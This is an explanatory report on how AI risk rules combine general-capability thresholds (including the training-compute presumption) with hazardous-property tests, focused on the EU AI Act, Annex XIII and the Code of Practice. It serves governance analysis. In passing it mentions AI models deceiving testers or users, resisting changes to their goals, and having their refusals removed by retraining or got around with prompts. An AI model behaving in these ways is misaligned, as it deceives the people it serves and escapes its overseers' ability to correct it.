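# Combining capability thresholds and hazardous-property thresholds in AI risk classification

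## Capability, hazardous properties and the ways a rule can combine them

Governments and AI developers sort AI models into risk classes so that the heaviest duties, such as safety testing, incident reporting and protection against theft, fall on the models most likely to cause serious harm. Some rules classify models by general capability, on the reasoning that a more capable model can do more damage. Others classify them by a specific hazardous property, such as skill with biological weapons or a tendency to deceive users. A rule has a combined criterion when its outcome depends on both general capability and a hazardous property. Drafters have defined and combined these two parts in quite different ways, which affects which models a rule covers.

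### General capability

General capability is how well a model performs across many kinds of task. It is related to general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Evaluators measure general capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and often combine many scores into one figure, which hides differences between skills. The report describes current performance as "jagged" because leading systems reach gold-medal level on mathematical olympiad questions, yet struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Two models with the same overall score may therefore differ widely in the one skill that worries a regulator.

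Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, offers a more exact account. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model in which a capability is a hidden quantity θ. The probability of success on a task of difficulty b is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and a sets how steeply the probability changes around θ = b. The probability is one half when θ = b, and more capability always raises it. A capability threshold is therefore easy to write, because the drafter can choose a level and count everything above it.

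### Three kinds of hazardous property

A hazardous property is a specific feature that makes a capable model dangerous. The term covers dangerous skills, harmful propensities, and risky features of a model's design, training data or operation.

A dangerous capability is the ability to do a particular harmful thing. The standard example is giving clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. It appears in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

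A propensity is what a model tends to do when it is able to do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between ability and tendency, and supplies test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism. Propensities do not follow the capability curve, because too little of a tendency can be as bad as too much. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a reckless model chooses the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10. Their formula multiplies two logistic curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), with a scaling factor, so that success is likely when the propensity lies between the lower limit b₁ and the upper limit b₂, and less likely on either side. If b₂ goes to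 infinity, there is no upper limit and the formula reduces to the ordinary capability model. A rule that applies "above the threshold" may therefore not be enough for a propensity, and the drafter has to state which direction is harmful or specify a range.

The remaining kind of hazardous property concerns how a developer built the model, what data it was trained on and how it runs. Examples are training on biological data, a design for pursuing long-term plans, and operation without human approval of each step. The last example overlaps with affordance, which is what a model's setting lets it do, given its tools, access and oversight.

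In practice, the categories overlap. The European Union's code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists possible sources of risk under similar headings, with 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other features of the model or its surroundings. Deception appears both as a capability and as an example of a propensity to use capabilities in harmful ways. Autonomy also appears twice, as a capability and as the degree of human oversight the model is under. Long-horizon planning is listed as a capability, although a rule could equally cover models that developers build to plan over long periods, however well they score at it. Whether a rule treats a trait as a capability or a propensity affects how an evaluator tests for it. An evaluator tests the capability to deceive by instructing the model to deceive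 and scoring how well it succeeds, and tests the propensity by giving the model an opportunity to deceive and observing whether it does so unprompted.

### When both halves are capabilities

A dangerous skill is itself a capability, and a test of pathogen knowledge measures it as any other benchmark would. A rule that requires both high general capability and skill in biological weapons therefore combines a broad capability with a narrow one. If the narrow skill always rose with general capability, requiring both would add little, since it would amount to using whichever threshold was harder to reach. The link is weaker than that because models' abilities are uneven across tasks, and specialised models weaken it further. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, object that a narrow focus on the advanced capabilities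 of frontier models sidelines present risks, especially where those models are combined with smaller, single-domain tools.

Propensities provide different information from capabilities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but lets gender or age influence the assignments. More skill at scheduling would not remove the bias. They argue that sufficient capability and certain propensities together drive risk, but their experiments support a more modest claim. They used prompts to push six families of language models towards one end or the other of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and making claims about things one does not know. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. This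 is good evidence that the two carry separate information. It is weaker evidence for any legal rule, because the experiments measured success at tasks rather than harm, and a regulator would not call any of the four tendencies catastrophic.

The most suitable hazardous property to pair with capability also depends on the kind of harm. A dangerous skill suits the risk of misuse, because a criminal who uses a model to plan an attack already has the bad intention and needs only a model that has the skill and doesn't refuse. A propensity suits the risk that people lose control of the model, because the model's own tendencies explain much more of the harm when nobody asked for it.

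### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Many rules use training compute instead of measuring capability. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary arithmetic steps, used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The justification is scaling laws, the observed pattern that models perform better when developers train them with more compute and data. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some researchers want thresholds based on several metrics because scaling laws are empirical observations, not laws of nature.

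Compute is useful to a regulator because it is a number, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't require agreement on a benchmark. But it is less objective than it looks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it compares across three jurisdictions all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

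The larger difficulty is that a model trained with less compute can be more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 performed better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. The reason is a change in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Until recently, most developers of language models used about 100 times as much compute for initial training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training "reasoning" models let developers cut the compute used in initial training by roughly a factor of ten and still get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200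 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark. If Epoch AI is right about the two models, a compute threshold set anywhere between their totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

GPT-4.5 was an earlier example of the same weakness, but in the opposite direction. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst said he believed OpenAI had thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from its competitor Anthropic.

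Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute again, so the correlation may well recover. A recovery would not settle how to define a model's training compute. Epoch AI points out that when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the small model's total. Epoch AI's comparison also includes only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute for all the experiments behind GPT-5 than for those behind GPT-4.5.

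Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, work through four ways in which a developer can gain capability while staying under a compute line:

- Fine-tuning, or further training on selected data, improves performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute.
- Reusing an existing model, for example by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, can save up to about ten times the compute.
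- Expanding a trained model into a bigger one saves 20–76%.
- Spending more compute at inference, when the model is answering, can replace training compute: 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually allows about 100 times less training.

Pistillo and Villalobos still see a use for compute thresholds in pre-selecting models for attention, but they want the law to count these savings. *Beyond Training* (2026), which considers inference, similarly treats compute as a useful first screen that does not govern what happens once a model is trained.

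A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. Many of those models will be well behind the leading ones by then.

### Four ways of joining the criteria

Suppose that a regulator has a measure of general capability, or a stand-in for it, and a test that shows whether a hazardous property is present. There are four main ways to put them together:

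- Both required (AND): the rule covers a model if it is above the capability line and has the property.
- Either suffices (OR): the rule covers a model if it is above the capability line or has the property.
- Screen, then test: only a model above a cheap capability line undergoes the property test, and the test result decides.
- Lowered line: the rule covers every model above a high capability line, and a model with the property above a lower one.

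The least familiar way to combine capability and hazardous properties is to lower the capability threshold for models with a hazardous property. For example, if the threshold on a capability index is normally 100 but drops to 60 for models with the property, the rule covers a model that scores 80 only if it has the property.

The other rules are special cases of this arrangement. Call the high line H and the low line L. If no model reaches H, the property is necessary and the rule is an AND with its line at L. If L is zero, the property is sufficient and the rule is an OR. If H and L are equal, the property makes no difference and the rule screens on capability alone. If no model reaches H and L is zero, only the property counts. Choosing between the rules therefore largely means deciding how far to lower the capability line when the property is present.

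Screening models by capability before testing them for a hazardous property gives the same final classification as an AND rule, provided that the screen is the same as the rule's capability criterion. A plain AND rule requires someone to know both facts about any model in doubt, whereas with a screen, models below the threshold don't need a property test. But if the screen is training compute, it excludes a capable model trained with less compute than the threshold before anyone has tested it for the property.

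### The two-by-two grid

If each criterion has only two values, every model falls into one of four cells.

| | Property present | Property absent |
|---|---|---|
| High general capability | Capable and hazardous | Capable, property absent |
| Low general capability | Weak but hazardous | Weak, property absent |

The next table shows how each rule treats the cells. "In" means the rule covers the model. "Behaviour-only screening" stands for any rule based only on the hazardous property.

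| Rule | Capable and hazardous | Capable, property absent | Weak but hazardous | Weak, property absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-only | In | In | Out | Out |
| Behaviour-only | In | Out | In | Out |
| Both required (AND) | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Either suffices (OR) | In | In | In | Out |
| Screen, then test | In, after the test | Out, after the test | Out, with no test | Out, with no test |
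| Lowered line | In | In | In if above the lower line | Out |

All six rules differ only in how they classify capable models without the hazardous property and weak models with it.

The argument for exempting a capable model that shows no hazardous property is mainly about the burden of evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a compute threshold may inundate evaluators with large models whose capabilities are all benign. The argument for covering such a model is that a test may have missed a hazardous property, or the model may acquire one later. The EU code's risk sources include access to tools and how easily an adversary can remove a model's guardrails, and both can change after a test. Under an AND rule, whether a capable model is covered depends entirely on the property test, so one that passes by mistake is not covered. An OR rule or a lowered threshold would still cover it.

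How much it matters that an AND rule excludes weak but hazardous models depends on the hazardous property. Ignoring a weak chatbot that tends to deceive does little harm, because the chatbot is bad at deceiving. But a small model that specialises in designing pathogens can be dangerous even though its general capability may be low because of that specialisation. The Frontier Model Forum makes this criticism of compute thresholds, which can leave out smaller models with harmful capabilities. Requiring both criteria therefore suits propensities better than dangerous skills. For skills and risky training data, there is a stronger case for applying a lower capability threshold. Screening for behaviour alone can also catch small specialised models, but only if someone tests every model, however weak.

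The grid is a simplification, because capability and most properties come in degrees. A property counts as "present" when its score has passed a second threshold, which someone has to choose. The dual-trigger framework, a 2025 proposal for classifying models under the EU Act, explicitly sets benchmark scores for safety alongside those for capability.

### Scope thresholds and action thresholds

So far, "covered" has meant any legal consequence, but there are two kinds of threshold. A scope threshold determines which models a law or framework applies to. An action threshold determines what must happen to a model already within scope: stronger safeguards, a pause in development, or a decision not to release.

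Experts mostly accept that selecting AI systems for scrutiny and judging whether their risk is acceptable call for different criteria. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 to 2 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Respondents agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20). One respondent to a parallel public consultation called compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". Survey respondents agreed less strongly that compute could identify systems for further scrutiny (0.68). Those from the private sector leaned slightly against this use (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). For capability thresholds, the role with the most support was showing when a model needs additional safeguards (1.21),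 well ahead of deciding whether to pause development (0.50).

The usual defence of a crude scope line is that falling within scope has only minor consequences. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that where the only duty is procedural, such as registering a model with the government, a compute or cost threshold does little harm when it catches the wrong model. Rules that restrict deployment, by contrast, need careful weighing of costs and benefits, and criteria that officials can adapt over time. This defence is persuasive for registration but weakens as the duties grow heavier. The projected rise in the number of models above 10^25 FLOP would also add to the load on regulators and developers.

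The natural criterion for action thresholds would be risk itself, meaning the probability and severity of harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but too hard to evaluate reliably for now. They recommend that companies define how much risk is too much, use that to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on capability. The term "capability threshold" can be ambiguous in company frameworks. Schuett and colleagues note that it sometimes means a level of capability alone and sometimes a level paired with the safeguards it calls for.

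A combined criterion can apply its capability test and its hazardous-property test at different stages of the same regime. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), cited here from Zacherl's unofficial online edition, is an example. Its safety commitments bind only providers of models that count as posing systemic risk under the Act. Providers who sign then analyse each risk, with propensities and affordances among the possible sources, and decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model. Hazardous properties can therefore affect the decision about a model even if they did not bring it within the rules. But if a weak but hazardous model falls outside the scope, the code never requires anyone to look for the hazardous property.

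## The EU AI Act: systemic risk by capability, with other criteria behind it

The EU AI Act requires providers to look for hazardous properties only if their models are in its top class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Most models enter this class because they are highly capable, or because their training compute suggests that they are. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also classify a model by its own decision, using an annex whose criteria include autonomy, access to tools and number of users. People disagree over whether high capability is enough for a model to belong in the class, or whether the model must also pose a systemic risk in a separate sense.

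### The definitions

To be classified as posing systemic risk, a model must first count as a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* limits the term to models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The article sets no numerical threshold, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts it at 10^23 FLOP. A specialised model can fail this test before anyone considers how capable or hazardous it is. The protein model ESM3 is a likely example.

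Article 3 then defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". This standard is relative. It rises whenever a developer records a better result, so a model can fall below it without changing. Taken literally, it would cover only the few models that are level with the leader. The drafters seem to have had a wider group in mind, because the compute threshold that accompanies the definition is much looser. In July 2025 CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in the class, although GPT-4 was by then more than two years old. The definition also doesn't specify how to treat a model that matches the leaders in mathematics but trails them in most other areas.

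Systemic risk has a longer definition, with three elements:

- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build products and services on top of a model.

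The Act defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A reasonably foreseeable harm is enough, even if the model has not behaved badly in a test. That would include the harm a criminal could do with a model that simply follows instructions.

### The capability route and the compute presumption

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that suitable technical methods, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The second is that the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that level. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

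The presumption at 10^25 FLOP uses compute as a proxy for capability, which Recital 111 describes as one of the relevant approximations at the time of drafting. Recitals are explanatory passages at the front of an EU law that guide its interpretation but do not create duties of their own. Recital 111 also resolves part of the problem Epoch AI raised about how to count compute. Under the recital, a model's total includes all compute used to improve it before deployment, including initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the compute used to write the data counts toward the small model's total. The recital does not make clear whether the compute that trained the large model also counts. Compute used at inference, after release, is not counted, so one of the four ways Pistillo and Villalobos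 described to get around a compute threshold remains open.

The presumption does not apply below 10^25 FLOP, but a model that reaches the leading level of capability with less compute still belongs in the class under the wording of Article 51. The article names no benchmark or score, so nobody can look up whether such a model has crossed the line, as they can with compute. Much therefore depends on the provider's own judgement or on the Commission noticing the model.

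Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the second trigger can make a notice due before training has finished. If the Commission finds out about a model that the provider has not reported, it may classify the model itself.

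### The exception for a model without systemic risk

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, although it meets the capability condition, "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated". If they are not, and the provider cannot demonstrate that the model poses no systemic risk, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the class.

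Two kinds of provider could contest a classification based on training compute. The first has trained a large model that turned out mediocre. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without such capabilities cannot pose it, however much compute went into the training. The second has a model that is among the most capable, but argues that it is safe. The first argument corrects an error in the compute proxy, while the second brings the absence of a hazardous property into the classification.

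Article 52 provides for the second argument only alongside the notification, when the provider may have little experience of how people use the model. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the annex can request a reassessment after six months, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model was classified by the capability route. If that provider found a much better safety technique a year after notifying, it would have to rely on the Commission's goodwill.

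### What the Commission weighs under Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists criteria that the Commission must consider when it designates a model as having systemic risk. The first ones, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, concern the size of the model and its training. The later ones concern evaluations, autonomy and users. The table groups the criteria into capability, hazardous properties and reach, which is separate because the number of people who use a model is neither a capability nor a hazardous property.

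| Annex XIII criterion | Group |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) | Capability, by proxy |
| Quality or size of the training data set | Capability, by proxy |
| Training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy in its place | Capability, by proxy |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Mainly capability; a hazardous property where the data type is itself risky |
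| Benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including adaptability to new tasks | Capability |
| Level of autonomy | Hazardous property |
| Tools the model has access to | Hazardous property |
| Scalability | Between hazardous property and reach |
| Impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
| Number of registered end users | Reach |

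The annex does not separate these groups. It lists autonomy, scalability and access to tools in the same point as benchmarks and capability evaluations, as if they were all aspects of performance. They do overlap with performance, because a model that can work alone for hours is also more useful. But access to tools is part of the model's setting, and a provider can quickly grant or withdraw it without changing the model.

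The annex lists no propensities or safety tests. Under Recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and are also influenced by factors such as misuse, reliability, fairness, security, autonomy, access to tools, release strategy and the possibility of removing a model's guardrails. The recital also mentions control problems that arise when a model is not aligned with human intent. The annex omits several of these factors. The Commission could add propensities later, because it may amend the annex by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require a new law. The dual-trigger framework would go in that direction by putting safety benchmarks beside the capability ones.

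Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The criteria have no weights or minimum scores. In terms of the lowered line, a model with high autonomy or very many users may enter the class with less capability than it would otherwise need, but the annex doesn't specify how much less. This lets the Commission deal with a model that nobody foresaw, but makes it hard for providers to predict whether their models will be included. The reach criterion does include a figure for business users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines that criterion for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

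A model can qualify by having either capabilities or an "impact" equivalent to those of the most capable models. An earlier European Commission FAQ describes the Commission's designation power as a way to capture models whose impact matches that of the most advanced ones. Yet Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated a widely used model of middling ability, its provider could argue that such a model cannot, by definition, carry a systemic risk. Recital 111 helps the Commission because it treats high-impact capabilities and significant market impact due to reach as alternatives.

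### Does high capability suffice?

The wording of Article 51 suggests that high-impact capabilities alone are enough to place a model in the top class. A model "shall be classified" there if it meets "any of the following" conditions, and having high-impact capabilities is one of them. Recital 111 explains that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with such capabilities should count as presenting those risks. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) similarly describes the law as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. On this reading, systemic risk explains why the class exists but is not a separate test for entering it.

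Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, reject that reading. They concede that Article 51 seems to support it "at first glance", but argue from the Act's purpose and structure that a model must also exhibit systemic risk as Article 3 defines it. Otherwise all of the most advanced models would qualify, even one whose near-perfect guardrails kept it from posing such a risk. On their reading, high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, so the Act is an AND rule that requires both capability and systemic risk.

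Article 52 gives some support to both readings. It lets a capable model out of the class if the model poses no systemic risk, which would make no sense if capability settled the classification permanently. To that extent it supports Hacker and colleagues. But the article treats this outcome as exceptional and requires the provider to prove it. If systemic risk were an ordinary condition of classification, no exception would be needed, and the Commission would presumably have to establish the risk before classifying any model. The example of near-perfect guardrails is also much less persuasive, because Article 52 already lets that provider contest the classification. The text fits best with a rule that classifies models by capability but allows a provider to rebut the classification by proving that its model poses no systemic risk.

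The practical difference is easiest to see with a hypothetical model that was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, leads the main benchmarks, refuses every test request for help with weapons and never deceives its testers.

If capability alone determines classification, the model is in the systemic-risk class. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider can use the good test results to argue against the classification under Article 52, but the model stays in the class if the Commission finds them inconclusive.

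On the reading that Hacker and colleagues defend, the same results bear on whether the model belongs in the class at all. Inconclusive results might then keep it out, unless the Commission could show a foreseeable systemic risk by other means. A provider might even conclude from its own tests that it had nothing to notify, which illustrates the danger of an AND rule whose second condition rests on tests run by the company under scrutiny. That conclusion seems wrong, since the duty to notify depends on the capability condition, which the Act presumes is met above 10^25 FLOP.

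Under either reading, a model that passes the tests may still pose systemic risk. The definition covers reasonably foreseeable harm, and Recital 110 lists the removal of guardrails and the way a model is released among the factors that affect risk. If the provider of the imaginary model published its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone could retrain it to stop refusing. Its refusals in the test would then be little evidence about the risk. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers has a better case that it poses no systemic risk, but would still need to show that users cannot get around the refusals with prompts.

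### Only risks that grow with capability

Even if we read the rule as requiring both conditions, the hazard condition is narrower than it looks, because the risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues examine three possible meanings of this phrase.

The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, a phrase that can be read in three ways. It could refer to the category of risk, so that only kinds of harm found solely in the most advanced models count. That would exclude almost every risk, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. It could instead cover any risk that stems from an ability the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share it. False statements and large-scale discrimination would then qualify, because they can stem from the ability to produce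 text. Finally, it could refer to the level of risk, so that a risk counts if its combined probability and severity are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.

Hacker and colleagues prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the last interpretation prevails. This interpretation fits the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, where systemic risks increase with capability. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission also assumes that high-impact capabilities are more specific than the ability to generate text.

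Suppose a harm has a 4% chance of occurring with a leading model and a 1% chance with an ordinary one, and is equally severe with either. The leading model quadruples the risk, so the risk can be systemic. If the chance is instead 4% with both models, the risk is not systemic, even though the leading model is as dangerous as in the first case.

Defining systemic risk by capability works reasonably well for biological weapons, since a more capable model may give an attacker considerably more help. It works less well for propensities that don't depend on skill, such as the bias of the staff scheduler that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues described. Such a risk could fall outside the definition however widely the system is used. A tendency to deceive differs from this bias because a more capable model can act on it more effectively.

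Hacker and colleagues point to harms that the definition leaves out as a result. Image models well behind the frontier have produced sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, and older AI in banking has caused recurring failures. EU legislators have since addressed the first of these harms through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the Act and bans AI systems that create such images or child sexual abuse material. According to a law-firm update on Mondaq (2026), the ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that a company markets without reasonable measures to prevent it. Companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban is based on a hazardous property alone, not general capability, so it applies to small image generators as well as large ones.

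Hacker and colleagues also identify a "moving target problem". As new models appear, earlier ones cease to be among the most advanced and lose their classification, although their risks and uses haven't changed. The compute presumption has the opposite defect, because it stays at 10^25 FLOP while more and more models pass it. By 2028 the definition could cover a handful of leading models and the presumption well over a hundred. Providers of the models covered only by the presumption would have to notify and, if they wanted to leave the class, argue case by case that their models were exceptions. Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models to regulate. Lawmakers would make that choice openly, by compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. Such limits can be sensible for reasons of cost or clarity without implying that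 the models they exclude are safe.

### Hazardous properties after classification

Once a model is in the class, hazardous properties become much more important. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to meet their duties. Its first appendix requires signatories to consider three kinds of source when they work out how a model could cause systemic harm:

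- Capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, skills relevant to chemical or biological weapons, and long-horizon planning.
- Propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact), discriminatory bias, and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
- Affordances and other features of the setting, such as the degree of human oversight, access to tools and the number of users.

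Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this broader search will achieve much, because it draws less attention than the compulsory list, which refers to fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation. Discriminatory bias is thus a recognised source of risk but isn't linked to any compulsory risk. The Commission may take a wider view. Its statement on the start of enforcement, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four.

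Providers use these sources to build scenarios of how each risk could arise. They then test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and compare the result with risk tiers they defined beforehand. They may go ahead only if they find every systemic risk acceptable. CSET considers it critical to define the tiers first so that companies cannot adjust their tolerance to suit a launch date, though companies still choose the tiers themselves.

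CSET describes the tiers as based on model capabilities. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu says they can also be based on propensities, risk estimates and other measures. A provider may therefore define a tier by both a dangerous skill and a harmful tendency, but neither account suggests that it must. A framework whose tiers mention only capabilities appears to comply, in which case propensities would affect the risk estimate without having their own threshold.

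Providers must also leave a safety margin around each tier to allow for capabilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out what the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. The classification rule in Article 51 has no such margin.

Affordances matter most after release, when they can change even if the model does not. A provider might launch a chatbot after judging its risks acceptable, then six months later let it operate a computer by itself. The underlying model and its benchmark scores would be the same. Under the Code, the provider must repeat the whole risk assessment when there is a substantial change in how a model is used or integrated into a product. Signatories must also monitor capabilities, propensities and affordances for as long as the model is on the market.

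The Code also relaxes some duties for safer models. A provider must publish summaries of its safety framework and model report only in limited circumstances, and doesn't have to do so for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. The duty to give outside evaluators free access has a comparable exemption. So a capable model that tests well stays in the class, with somewhat lighter obligations. This is more cautious than removing it from the class, because the provider keeps looking for anything the tests missed.

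It is uncertain how much legal protection signatories get. CSET and Hacker and colleagues both write that following the Code brings a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would assume the provider is complying with the Act. But according to the European Parliament's note, updated in October 2026, only harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU formally recognises) can have that effect, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The note is probably right, because it is more recent and explicitly distinguishes the Code from harmonised standards. If so, signatories would have a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission would not have to assume that they comply.

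### The rules in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). An implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex governs how the Commission gets access to models for evaluation and selects independent experts. The Commission can therefore gather its own evidence on a model's capabilities and hazards, whereas under Article 52 it judges what a provider submits.

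Some models in the class are not yet subject to enforcement. According to the European Commission, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All four models that CSET named as examples are in this group.

The Commission's AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to providers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, remarks that the "simple request" was not as simple as the term suggests. By October the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security measures from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the Commission has not named the companies and that a request does not establish an infringement.

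The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII so far, although the scientific panel, which has 60 members and can prompt a designation, has held its first meeting. In the second half of 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which also brings duties to assess "systemic risks", but it did so under another law, the Digital Services Act. The threshold under that law is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, regardless of the underlying model's capability or its behaviour in tests. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* gives OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT search as about 159.1 million.

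The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets these rules, are dated 18 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on scope of obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives the same date and a document number from 2025. The update on Mondaq dates them to 18 July 2026, but the year is almost certainly a mistake, since the day and month match and there is no sign of a revised version. The Commission may still revise the guidelines. The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), expected them to develop as the technology did. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

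The compute threshold has not changed either. The consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Article 51, which sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, is unmarked. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and its earlier FAQ mentions both a different value and additional thresholds. Raising the figure would relieve providers of older and weaker models but leave the rule just as dependent on compute. The Commission could go further, because Recital 111 allows future thresholds to take account of how a provider releases a model and how many people may use it. Such a threshold would add release and reach to the capability route, where the only numerical threshold is now for compute.

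## A proposal to classify EU models by capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks together

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists capability benchmarks among the criteria for designating a model, but no safety tests. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes a "dual-trigger framework" that would classify general-purpose models with systemic risk by both their general capability and the harmful tendencies they show in tests.

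The study is one of six that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published in October 2025. Fifteen outside experts worked with the centre and the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025. The framework is Vanschoren's opinion, not the Commission's position. The centre's editors also warn readers not to attribute the recommendations to them.

### Why capability might not be enough

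Vanschoren argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous, though he accepts that advanced capabilities correlate strongly with the potential for new and harmful behaviour, such as sophisticated deception. He gives the example of a model that has unremarkable scores for general intelligence but helps people carry out cyberattacks or nuclear attacks. A benchmark that specialists wrote for the purpose might detect this danger, which a general reasoning benchmark would probably miss.

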